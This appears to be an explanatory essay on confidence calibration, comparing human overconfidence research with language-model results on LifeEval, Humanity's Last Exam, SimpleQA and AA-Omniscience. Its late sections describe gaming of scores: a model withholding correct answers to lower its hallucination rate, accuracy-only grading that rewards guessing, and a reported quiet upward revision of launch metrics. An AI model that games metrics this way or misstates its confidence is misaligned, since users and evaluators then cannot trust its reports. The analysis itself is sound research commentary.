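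Sorting the same reports by stated confidence, as a calibration curve does, gives a different picture. The answers given at 95% confidence are all to medium questions with an upward error, so only 75% of them are right. A person can therefore seem underconfident on easy questions and overconfident at high confidence levels in the same data.

Not knowing how hard a test is has a similar effect. Moore and Healy (2008) found that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, and their theory is that people with imperfect information make estimates that stay too close to what they expected beforehand. If a person usually gets a share m of questions right, gets a share a right on this test, and adjusts for only a fraction k of the difference, then

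$$\text{confidence}=m+k(a-m),\qquad \text{overconfidence}=(1-k)(m-a).$$

With m = 70% and k = 0.5, the person states 55% confidence on a test with 40% accuracy, which is 15 points too high, and 80% on a test with 90% accuracy, which is 10 points too low. Adjusting only halfway may still be the best anyone can do with a vague sense of how hard the test is, and the person may be well calibrated over all tests taken together.

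Overconfidence grows with difficulty whenever confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the exact conditions for the effect and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. It is therefore unsurprising in a language model, and measuring how large it is tells us more than showing that it occurs.

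Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error are using the word for something other than what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The example above partly supports him, because the person's overconfidence averages zero across the three kinds of question. The noise lowers overconfidence on easy questions and raises it on hard ones without adding any overall.

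### Trick questions and random samples

A second challenge concerned the choice of questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people's confidence is well matched to the questions they meet in ordinary life, but that experimenters pick unusual ones. A quiz is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

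According to their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on cues. In West Germany in the late 1980s, one cue to a city's size was whether it had a team in the top football league. When only one of two cities had a team, that city was the larger 91% of the time. A person who trusts the cue and states 91% confidence is calibrated over all such pairs, but badly overconfident on pairs chosen because the cue fails.

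Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this on 80 students in Konstanz. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger, covering every pair from a random sample of 25 West German cities. On the general-knowledge questions, they were right 52.9% of the time but had a mean confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. When they were completely sure, they were right on 72% of these questions and 91% of the city pairs. Overall overconfidence on the city pairs was close to zero, and Juslin (1994) found much the same with his own random samples.

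Juslin and colleagues later collected the results of all the comparable studies they could find. "Representative" here means that the researchers sampled at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world.

| | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence (%) | 73 | 73 |
| Accuracy (%) | 64 | 72 |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |
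| Overconfidence in hard samples matched at 65% accuracy (points) | 10 | 5 |

People stated the same confidence on both kinds of question, so they evidently did not account for how the questions were selected. The experimenters had informally made the same kind of selection that a benchmark's filter makes by rule.

Griffin and Tversky (1992) had already replied to the first of these studies. People got 72% of the random city pairs right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so difficulty alone could explain the difference in overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky then had people compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education. Accuracy was 68%, 51% and 49% respectively, and people were overconfident again. Brenner, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky (1996) also reported overconfidence on difficult questions.

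Griffin and Tversky preferred a psychological explanation. As Tversky (1992) summarizes it in *Decision Under Conflict*, people attend to how strongly the evidence points one way, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation, but give too little attention to its weight, such as the credibility of the writer. They become overconfident when the evidence points strongly one way but has little weight.

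Juslin and colleagues replied that this cannot be tested when accuracy is near 50%, because the confidence scale also starts at 50%, so average confidence can hardly be too low. The matched samples in the last row of the table are a better test. At equal accuracy, people were still twice as overconfident on selected questions as on representative ones, so difficulty was not the whole explanation. But they were still overconfident by five points on the hard representative questions, as Griffin and Tversky would have expected.

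Two corrections determine how much of that remainder is real. For each additional point of accuracy, overconfidence fell by 0.53 points across the representative samples and by 0.63 points in the 17 samples from the reviewers' own laboratory. Removing the effect of the scale's ends lowered the laboratory figure to 0.41.

The other correction is for luck. If people happen to do badly on a set of questions, the set looks harder than it is and they look more overconfident, because the same accuracy figure enters both measures. Juslin and colleagues avoided this by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. With both corrections, the slope fell to 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27. It was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but there could still be a moderate hard–easy effect.

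These studies are an imperfect guide to errors on Humanity's Last Exam because their questions have only two options. A person who guesses blindly on such questions and is always certain is overconfident by 50 points, so errors of 70 to 90 points are practically impossible.

### Difficulty without a filter

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without selecting questions by whether anyone fails them. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, a model predicts the age of death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The tasks range from predicting within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, which is easy, to predicting within one year for a newborn, which is nearly hopeless.

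LifeEval uses American life tables to find the true chance that each guess falls within the range, then compares confidence with this chance instead of with a single right or wrong outcome. This avoids errors from wrong answer keys and from the kind of luck that Juslin and colleagues had to correct for.

On the hardest version, with a range of one year, the 11 models were on average 34.2% confident when the true chance was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. On the easiest, with a range of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident when the true chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true chance rose by 82, which makes k in the formula above about 0.56.

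Michael and colleagues attribute the effect partly to noisy confidence, but noise of the kind in the first table is too weak to explain it alone. The models' errors would have to be about 59 points in each direction to lift an average from 9.6% to 34.2% just by setting reports below zero to zero (own calculation). Some models' reports also follow the true chance closely. The correlation between reported and true chance averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

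The table shows seven of the models. The slope is the rise in overconfidence for each point of added difficulty, so 0 means confidence falls by as much as difficulty rises, and 1 means confidence does not change. The last column repeats the errors on Humanity's Last Exam for comparison.

| Model | Mean confidence on LifeEval (%) | Mean true chance (%) | Slope | ECE on LifeEval (points) | RMS error on Humanity's Last Exam |
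|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2 | 54.4 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 | 53.8 | 0.09 | 2.5 | 72 |
| o3 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 0.33 | 6.3 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 54.5 | 0.60 | 8.5 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 53.5 | 0.87 | 18.5 | not listed |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8 | 53.0 | 1.00 | 26.7 | not listed |

All seven guessed about equally well, close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would achieve, so the differences in calibration come almost entirely from their stated confidence. Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident when the range was one year as when it was 20.

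DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no hard–easy effect on LifeEval, yet their calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam were above 70%. A likely reason is that each LifeEval question shows how hard it is. A model that knows how lifespans vary can work out that a one-year range is narrow. On the exam, a model has to judge from its own attempt whether it has understood the problem, and it may judge a mistaken argument to be sound.

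LifeEval is limited because its questions are all of one kind and the models may have seen the life tables in training. But Michael and colleagues found the same pattern on more ordinary tests. Most models were underconfident on science questions and reading passages, where they did well, and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where average accuracy was 58.6%.

### Models compared with people

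Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared three models with the people in Moore and Healy's experiments. They used high-school and college questions from MMLU and expert questions from GPQA, in physics, chemistry and biology. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. The physics results show how little it moved when a model simply gave an answer and a percentage:

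| Model | Accuracy, high school → expert (%) | ECE, high school → expert (points) | Upper limit on mean confidence (%, own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 → 43.3 | 20.6 → 43.4 | 92.6 → 86.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.0 → 35.0 | 28.4 → 47.0 | 88.4 → 82.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48.7 → 28.9 | 40.9 → 55.6 | 89.6 → 84.5 |

These limits, which are probably close to the models' actual confidence, fell by only a fifth to a quarter as much as accuracy.

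The comparison with people is less exact because the people and the models answered different questions. Xu and colleagues could not obtain the ones that Moore and Healy had used. All three models also date from 2024, and the reasoning models tested on LifeEval responded much more to difficulty.

Xu and colleagues reduced calibration error by changing how they asked for confidence. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without having it answer any, and collected its answers separately. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 43.4 to 21.1 points on expert physics and from 48.5 to 16.1 on expert chemistry. When the model answered the ten questions before estimating its score, its ECE was 32.2 on physics and 30.6 on chemistry.

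The students in Konstanz showed a similar pattern. Their confidence in individual general-knowledge answers was too high by the equivalent of seven answers in 50, but when they estimated their number of correct answers after each block of 50, they were off by only about one on average. However, a single estimate for ten questions does not show a user which answers to doubt.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, also had a volunteer answer their 200 questions and state a percentage each time. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer had a Brier score of 0.105. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. One volunteer says little about people in general, but the best models are at least not obviously worse than a careful person.

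A quarter of those questions had answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best-calibrated models mostly gave 25% confidence, the chance level with four options, but were right more often than that. They were underconfident on these hard questions, which is the reverse of the hard–easy effect. As on LifeEval, the difficulty was clear from the question.

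### Whether longer reasoning raises overconfidence

Longer reasoning could lower a model's confidence on hard questions or raise its confidence in wrong answers. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini and found that, averaged over five benchmarks, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. They conclude that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more, but their results are more mixed than that.

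The effect of extra reasoning on calibration depended on whether it produced more right answers. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, an easier set, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, ECE rose by much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

When a question asks for a single fact that a model never learned, reasoning can produce arguments for a guess without supplying the fact. Asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, one model guessed 1961 from the years when the two were active and stated 75% confidence. The correct answer was 1969. When a second session was given this reasoning and told to find flaws, confidence in 1961 dropped to 20%. This kind of review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

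ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that more reasoning mostly helped GPT-5. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The two results are compatible. Half of the questions in *Confidence Bench* are calculations and spatial puzzles, where reasoning can find the answer, and the Brier score also improves when a model simply gets more answers right.

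### How much difficulty explains of errors of 70 to 90

Under the formula for a person who adjusts only partly for difficulty, a model that gets 90% of its usual questions right and 3% of the exam's is overconfident by 87 points on the exam if it doesn't adjust at all. If it adjusts by 56% of the difference (k = 0.56), like the average model on LifeEval, it is overconfident by 38 points. An overconfidence of 80 points requires k to be below 0.1.

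GPT-4o comes fairly close to this on questions that nobody had filtered against models. If its confidence kept falling at the rate seen between high-school and expert physics, it would state about 78% confidence at its 2.7% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, an overconfidence of about 76 points (own calculation). Its actual confidence on the exam was at least 82%. The extrapolation goes far beyond the range of the data, but it suggests that confidence falling this slowly, combined with accuracy this low, is enough to produce most of the error.

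It does not explain why accuracy was so low. Filtering is part of the reason, and the exam's results alone cannot separate the effects of difficulty and selection. In the studies of people, matching the samples by accuracy separated these effects, and selection doubled the overconfidence. A similar test for models would compare filtered and unfiltered questions on which a model is equally accurate.

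Difficulty also cannot explain why o3's calibration error on the exam was less than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's at about the same accuracy. But part of that gap reflects o3's general caution, which also appeared on easy mathematics.

Training also raises confidence for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open models before and after their training as assistants, using the same MMLU questions. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, which should have reduced overconfidence, but the ECE rose by 13.1 points. Those figures use the probabilities the models assign to the answer options. When the models instead stated a percentage for each option in turn, the average ECE was 39 points before the training and 61 points for the finished assistants in their usual chat format (own calculation).

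## AA-Omniscience and the dispute over calibration error as a measure of hallucination

On the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues call calibration errors above 80%, paired with accuracy below 10%, "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) replies that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. It proposes that benchmarks instead penalize wrong answers, so that a model does better to admit that it does not know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, scores models in roughly this way.

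### Two counterexamples

A model that gets every question wrong has a calibration error of zero if it states 0% confidence each time. If it got every question right and still stated 0%, its calibration error would be 100 points, the maximum, even though it never hallucinated.

The example of the model that is always wrong depends on what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood, even if the model reports low confidence in it. Someone who counts only confident falsehoods could reply that an answer given with 0% confidence is not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that it is often better to withhold such an answer, because some users ignore low-confidence warnings. The example of the model that is always right holds under either definition.

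Neither model resembles the ones tested on the exam. When accuracy is close to zero, as it was for GPT-4o, a very high calibration error can only come from high confidence in wrong answers. Phan and colleagues base their claim on high calibration error and low accuracy together, and the claim holds up fairly well for the early models. It is weaker for models that answer half the questions correctly, because some of their calibration error may come from underconfidence.

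A more practical problem is that the exam's judge treats a missing confidence percentage as 100%, so a model that declined every question could get the maximum calibration error without making a false statement.

Kalai and colleagues quote the preprint of Humanity's Last Exam as calling calibration error "indicative of confabulation/hallucination". The matching passage in the *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, does not mention hallucination.

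### Calibrated models that state falsehoods

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, can be well calibrated and still hallucinate. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. A model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability is calibrated, since each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but almost any date it names will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for facts that follow no pattern:

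$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \text{small terms}.$$

Here err is the rate at which the model produces false statements, and sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The small terms shrink as the training set and the number of possible wrong answers grow. The remaining term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the responses it considers likely with how often those responses occur in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

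A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it is badly calibrated in this sense. The theorem concerns the probability of text, so it does not show that a chatbot must state false percentages or hallucinate. Developers can train a base model to decline to answer.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks discourage that training. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, so declining is never the best choice. If two models know the same facts, one that guesses when unsure will rank higher than one that declines.

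Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that prominent leaderboards use. Nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades conversations out of 10, and under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score lower than a response with factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration error, but its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument when it launched AA-Omniscience, and extended it to the companies that train the models.

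The proof shows which behavior earns the highest score, but Kalai and colleagues ran no training experiment to measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers chasing high scores. Xuan and colleagues' results with small Qwen models make such an effect more plausible, since a reward that took confidence into account improved both calibration and discrimination.

### The confidence above which answering pays

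Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs p points. A model with a probability q of being right then expects

$$q - p(1-q)$$

points from answering. This is more than zero when

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold t instead and set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is the same rule. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

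Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of 9 for SimpleQA, which puts the threshold for answering at 90%. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, since 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1. At 95% it would gain half a point. The total score on a test is positive only if the model gets more than 90% of its attempts right, and none of the eight models they tested came close. The table shows scores for four of them with penalties of 1 and 9.

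| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy (%) | Declined (%) | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 (own calculation) | Points per 100 questions, penalty 9 (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | −5 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | −23 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | −7 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | −14 | −168 |

With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Sonnet has the best score of the eight models, mostly because it declined three quarters of the questions. Its score is still below the zero that a model would get by declining every question.

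The comparison is unfair because the prompts did not mention a penalty. Guessing at 60% confidence raises a model's expected score when only accuracy counts, but lowers it when a wrong answer loses 9 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the prompt to state the confidence threshold and the penalty. One model can then score best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. They call this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence. They also want these instructions in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would do little to change the incentive to guess.

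SimpleQA's own summary figure, the F-score, rewards guessing more than it may seem to. Wei and colleagues note that a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. The actual threshold is lower (own derivation). With c right answers, i wrong ones and n declined,

$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the F-score's denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2q to the numerator on average, where q is the chance that the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score when q is greater than F/2, where F is the current score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so any guess with more than a 19.2% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

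### How AA-Omniscience chooses and scores its questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. One question in the set asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong.

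The firm tested each question on models from many leading developers and used the results to filter the set so that it was hard enough, but Jackson and colleagues report neither the exact rule nor the share of questions removed. As on Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions that survived filtering limits how confident a calibrated model can be, but readers cannot calculate that limit here. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favor related models.

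In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models, and it now uses 3,000. Most models score lower on this version, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some questions are public, but across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models do better on questions they could have seen.

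Models answer from memory, without tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model answers that it doesn't know and then suggests two possible names, the response counts as not attempted, whereas SimpleQA's grader would mark it incorrect.

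With c correct, m partly correct and i incorrect answers, and a questions declined, the two main figures are

$$\text{Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+m+i+a},\qquad \text{Hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{m+i+a}.$$

The index, which the firm now calls the net score, uses a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right.

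Filtering distorts the hallucination rate less than it distorts calibration error. If a filter removes only questions that a model answers correctly, the model's hallucination rate stays the same, because the rate excludes correct answers. A model that never declines and is never partly right has a rate of 100% however hard the test is, while the calibration error it would have if it always claimed certainty rises as its accuracy falls. A filter could still raise the hallucination rate if it kept questions that drew false answers and dropped those that models declined, as SimpleQA's did to some extent.

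### The unstated threshold

With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident, but the prompt includes neither number. A cautious model might reasonably decline unless it is 90% sure. In the following example (own calculation), a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 questions, a 60% chance on 30, and a 20% chance on another 30.

| The model answers when its chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate (%) | Index | Points with penalty 9 |
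|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always answers) | 62 | 38 | 0 | 100 | 24 | −280 |
| 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 32 | 42 | −70 |
| 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3 | 36 | 20 |

The model has the same factual knowledge in every row and could give perfectly calibrated percentages if prompted. Its hallucination rate still ranges from 3% to 100%, solely because the rows differ in how often it answers.

The firm's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, implies yet another threshold. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model with accuracy A and hallucination rate H, one more attempt raises the weighted total only if the chance of being right is above (own derivation)

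$$\frac{1}{2(1-A)+(1-H)}.$$

This threshold is about 83% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, based on the accuracies and rates reported in late 2026. No model could work out its threshold from the prompt.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the first results, GPT-5 at high effort and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26% and it scored higher on the index than GPT-5. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the penalty for a wrong answer could be lowered to 0.5, which would reduce the confidence threshold for answering to one in three.

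Scores have since risen a great deal, but hallucination rates still vary widely. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The table gives the three highest net scores on the firm's page at the start of November.

| Model | Net score | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers as share of all questions (%, own calculation) |
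|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59 (own calculation) | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 65 (own calculation) | 50 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68 | 69 (own calculation) | 22 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon made the fewest mistakes. When Carbon gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 79% for Opus 5.5. Carbon would therefore have a positive score even with a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer. No model achieved this on SimpleQA in 2024, though SimpleQA's questions are different.

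Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not among the top three by net score, so its net score can't have been above 46. That means it got at most about 49% of the questions right (own calculation). It may be able to answer fewer questions than the leading models, or it may decline questions it could have answered.

The term "hallucination rate" can also refer to different quantities. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The rate depends on both the choice of questions and the denominator. Opus 5.5's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience equal 17% of all questions,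 21% of the full answers it gave, and 50% of the questions it did not get right.

### Abstention and stated confidence in the same models

SimpleQA allows the cleanest comparison of the two measures, because Wei and colleagues reported both answer grades and calibration for the same questions. Applying the AA-Omniscience formula to their grades gives a hallucination rate of 69% for o1-mini and 84% for o1-preview (own calculation). o1-mini is more cautious by this measure, but o1-preview's stated confidence was better calibrated, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. The difference in accuracy explains at least part of the reversal, because o1-preview got 43% of the questions right and o1-mini only 8%.

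Three newer models have results on both AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate can be estimated from its index of 13 and its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a hallucination rate 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

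| Model | Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience (%) | RMS calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam | Error as share of always-certain baseline (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 50 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 85 (own calculation) | 56 (text-only questions) | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 47 (own calculation) | 51 | 95% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does best on abstention, and GPT-5 does best on stated confidence. Between the two Gemini versions, the hallucination rate fell by nearly half, while the calibration error stayed just as close to its baseline. Google seems to have made the model much more willing to decline factual questions without lowering the confidence it states on hard academic ones. The tests differ in other ways too, since AA-Omniscience asks for facts from memory, while Humanity's Last Exam often requires long reasoning and its prompt gives no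 option to decline. Three models are also too few to show how the measures relate in general.

A model can easily get a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest index. A model can even lower its rate by withholding correct answers. If it gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%. If it also declines 30 of the questions it got right, its rate falls to 29%, although the model is no more truthful and much less useful. The index reflects this loss by dropping from 40 to 10.

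Calibration error has the opposite weakness, since it does not reward a model for declining to answer. But it preserves information about confidence that abstention does not. A user who sees 55% beside one answer and 99% beside another can decide which to check, while AA-Omniscience counts both simply as attempts. If evaluators calculate calibration error only on the questions a model attempts, as *KoSimpleQA* does, the result also depends on which questions the model declines. If Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 had both stated 100% confidence in every full answer they gave on AA-Omniscience, their calibration errors on those answers would be about 7 and 21 points, respectively. The difference would come entirely from how often each model was right when it chose to answer.
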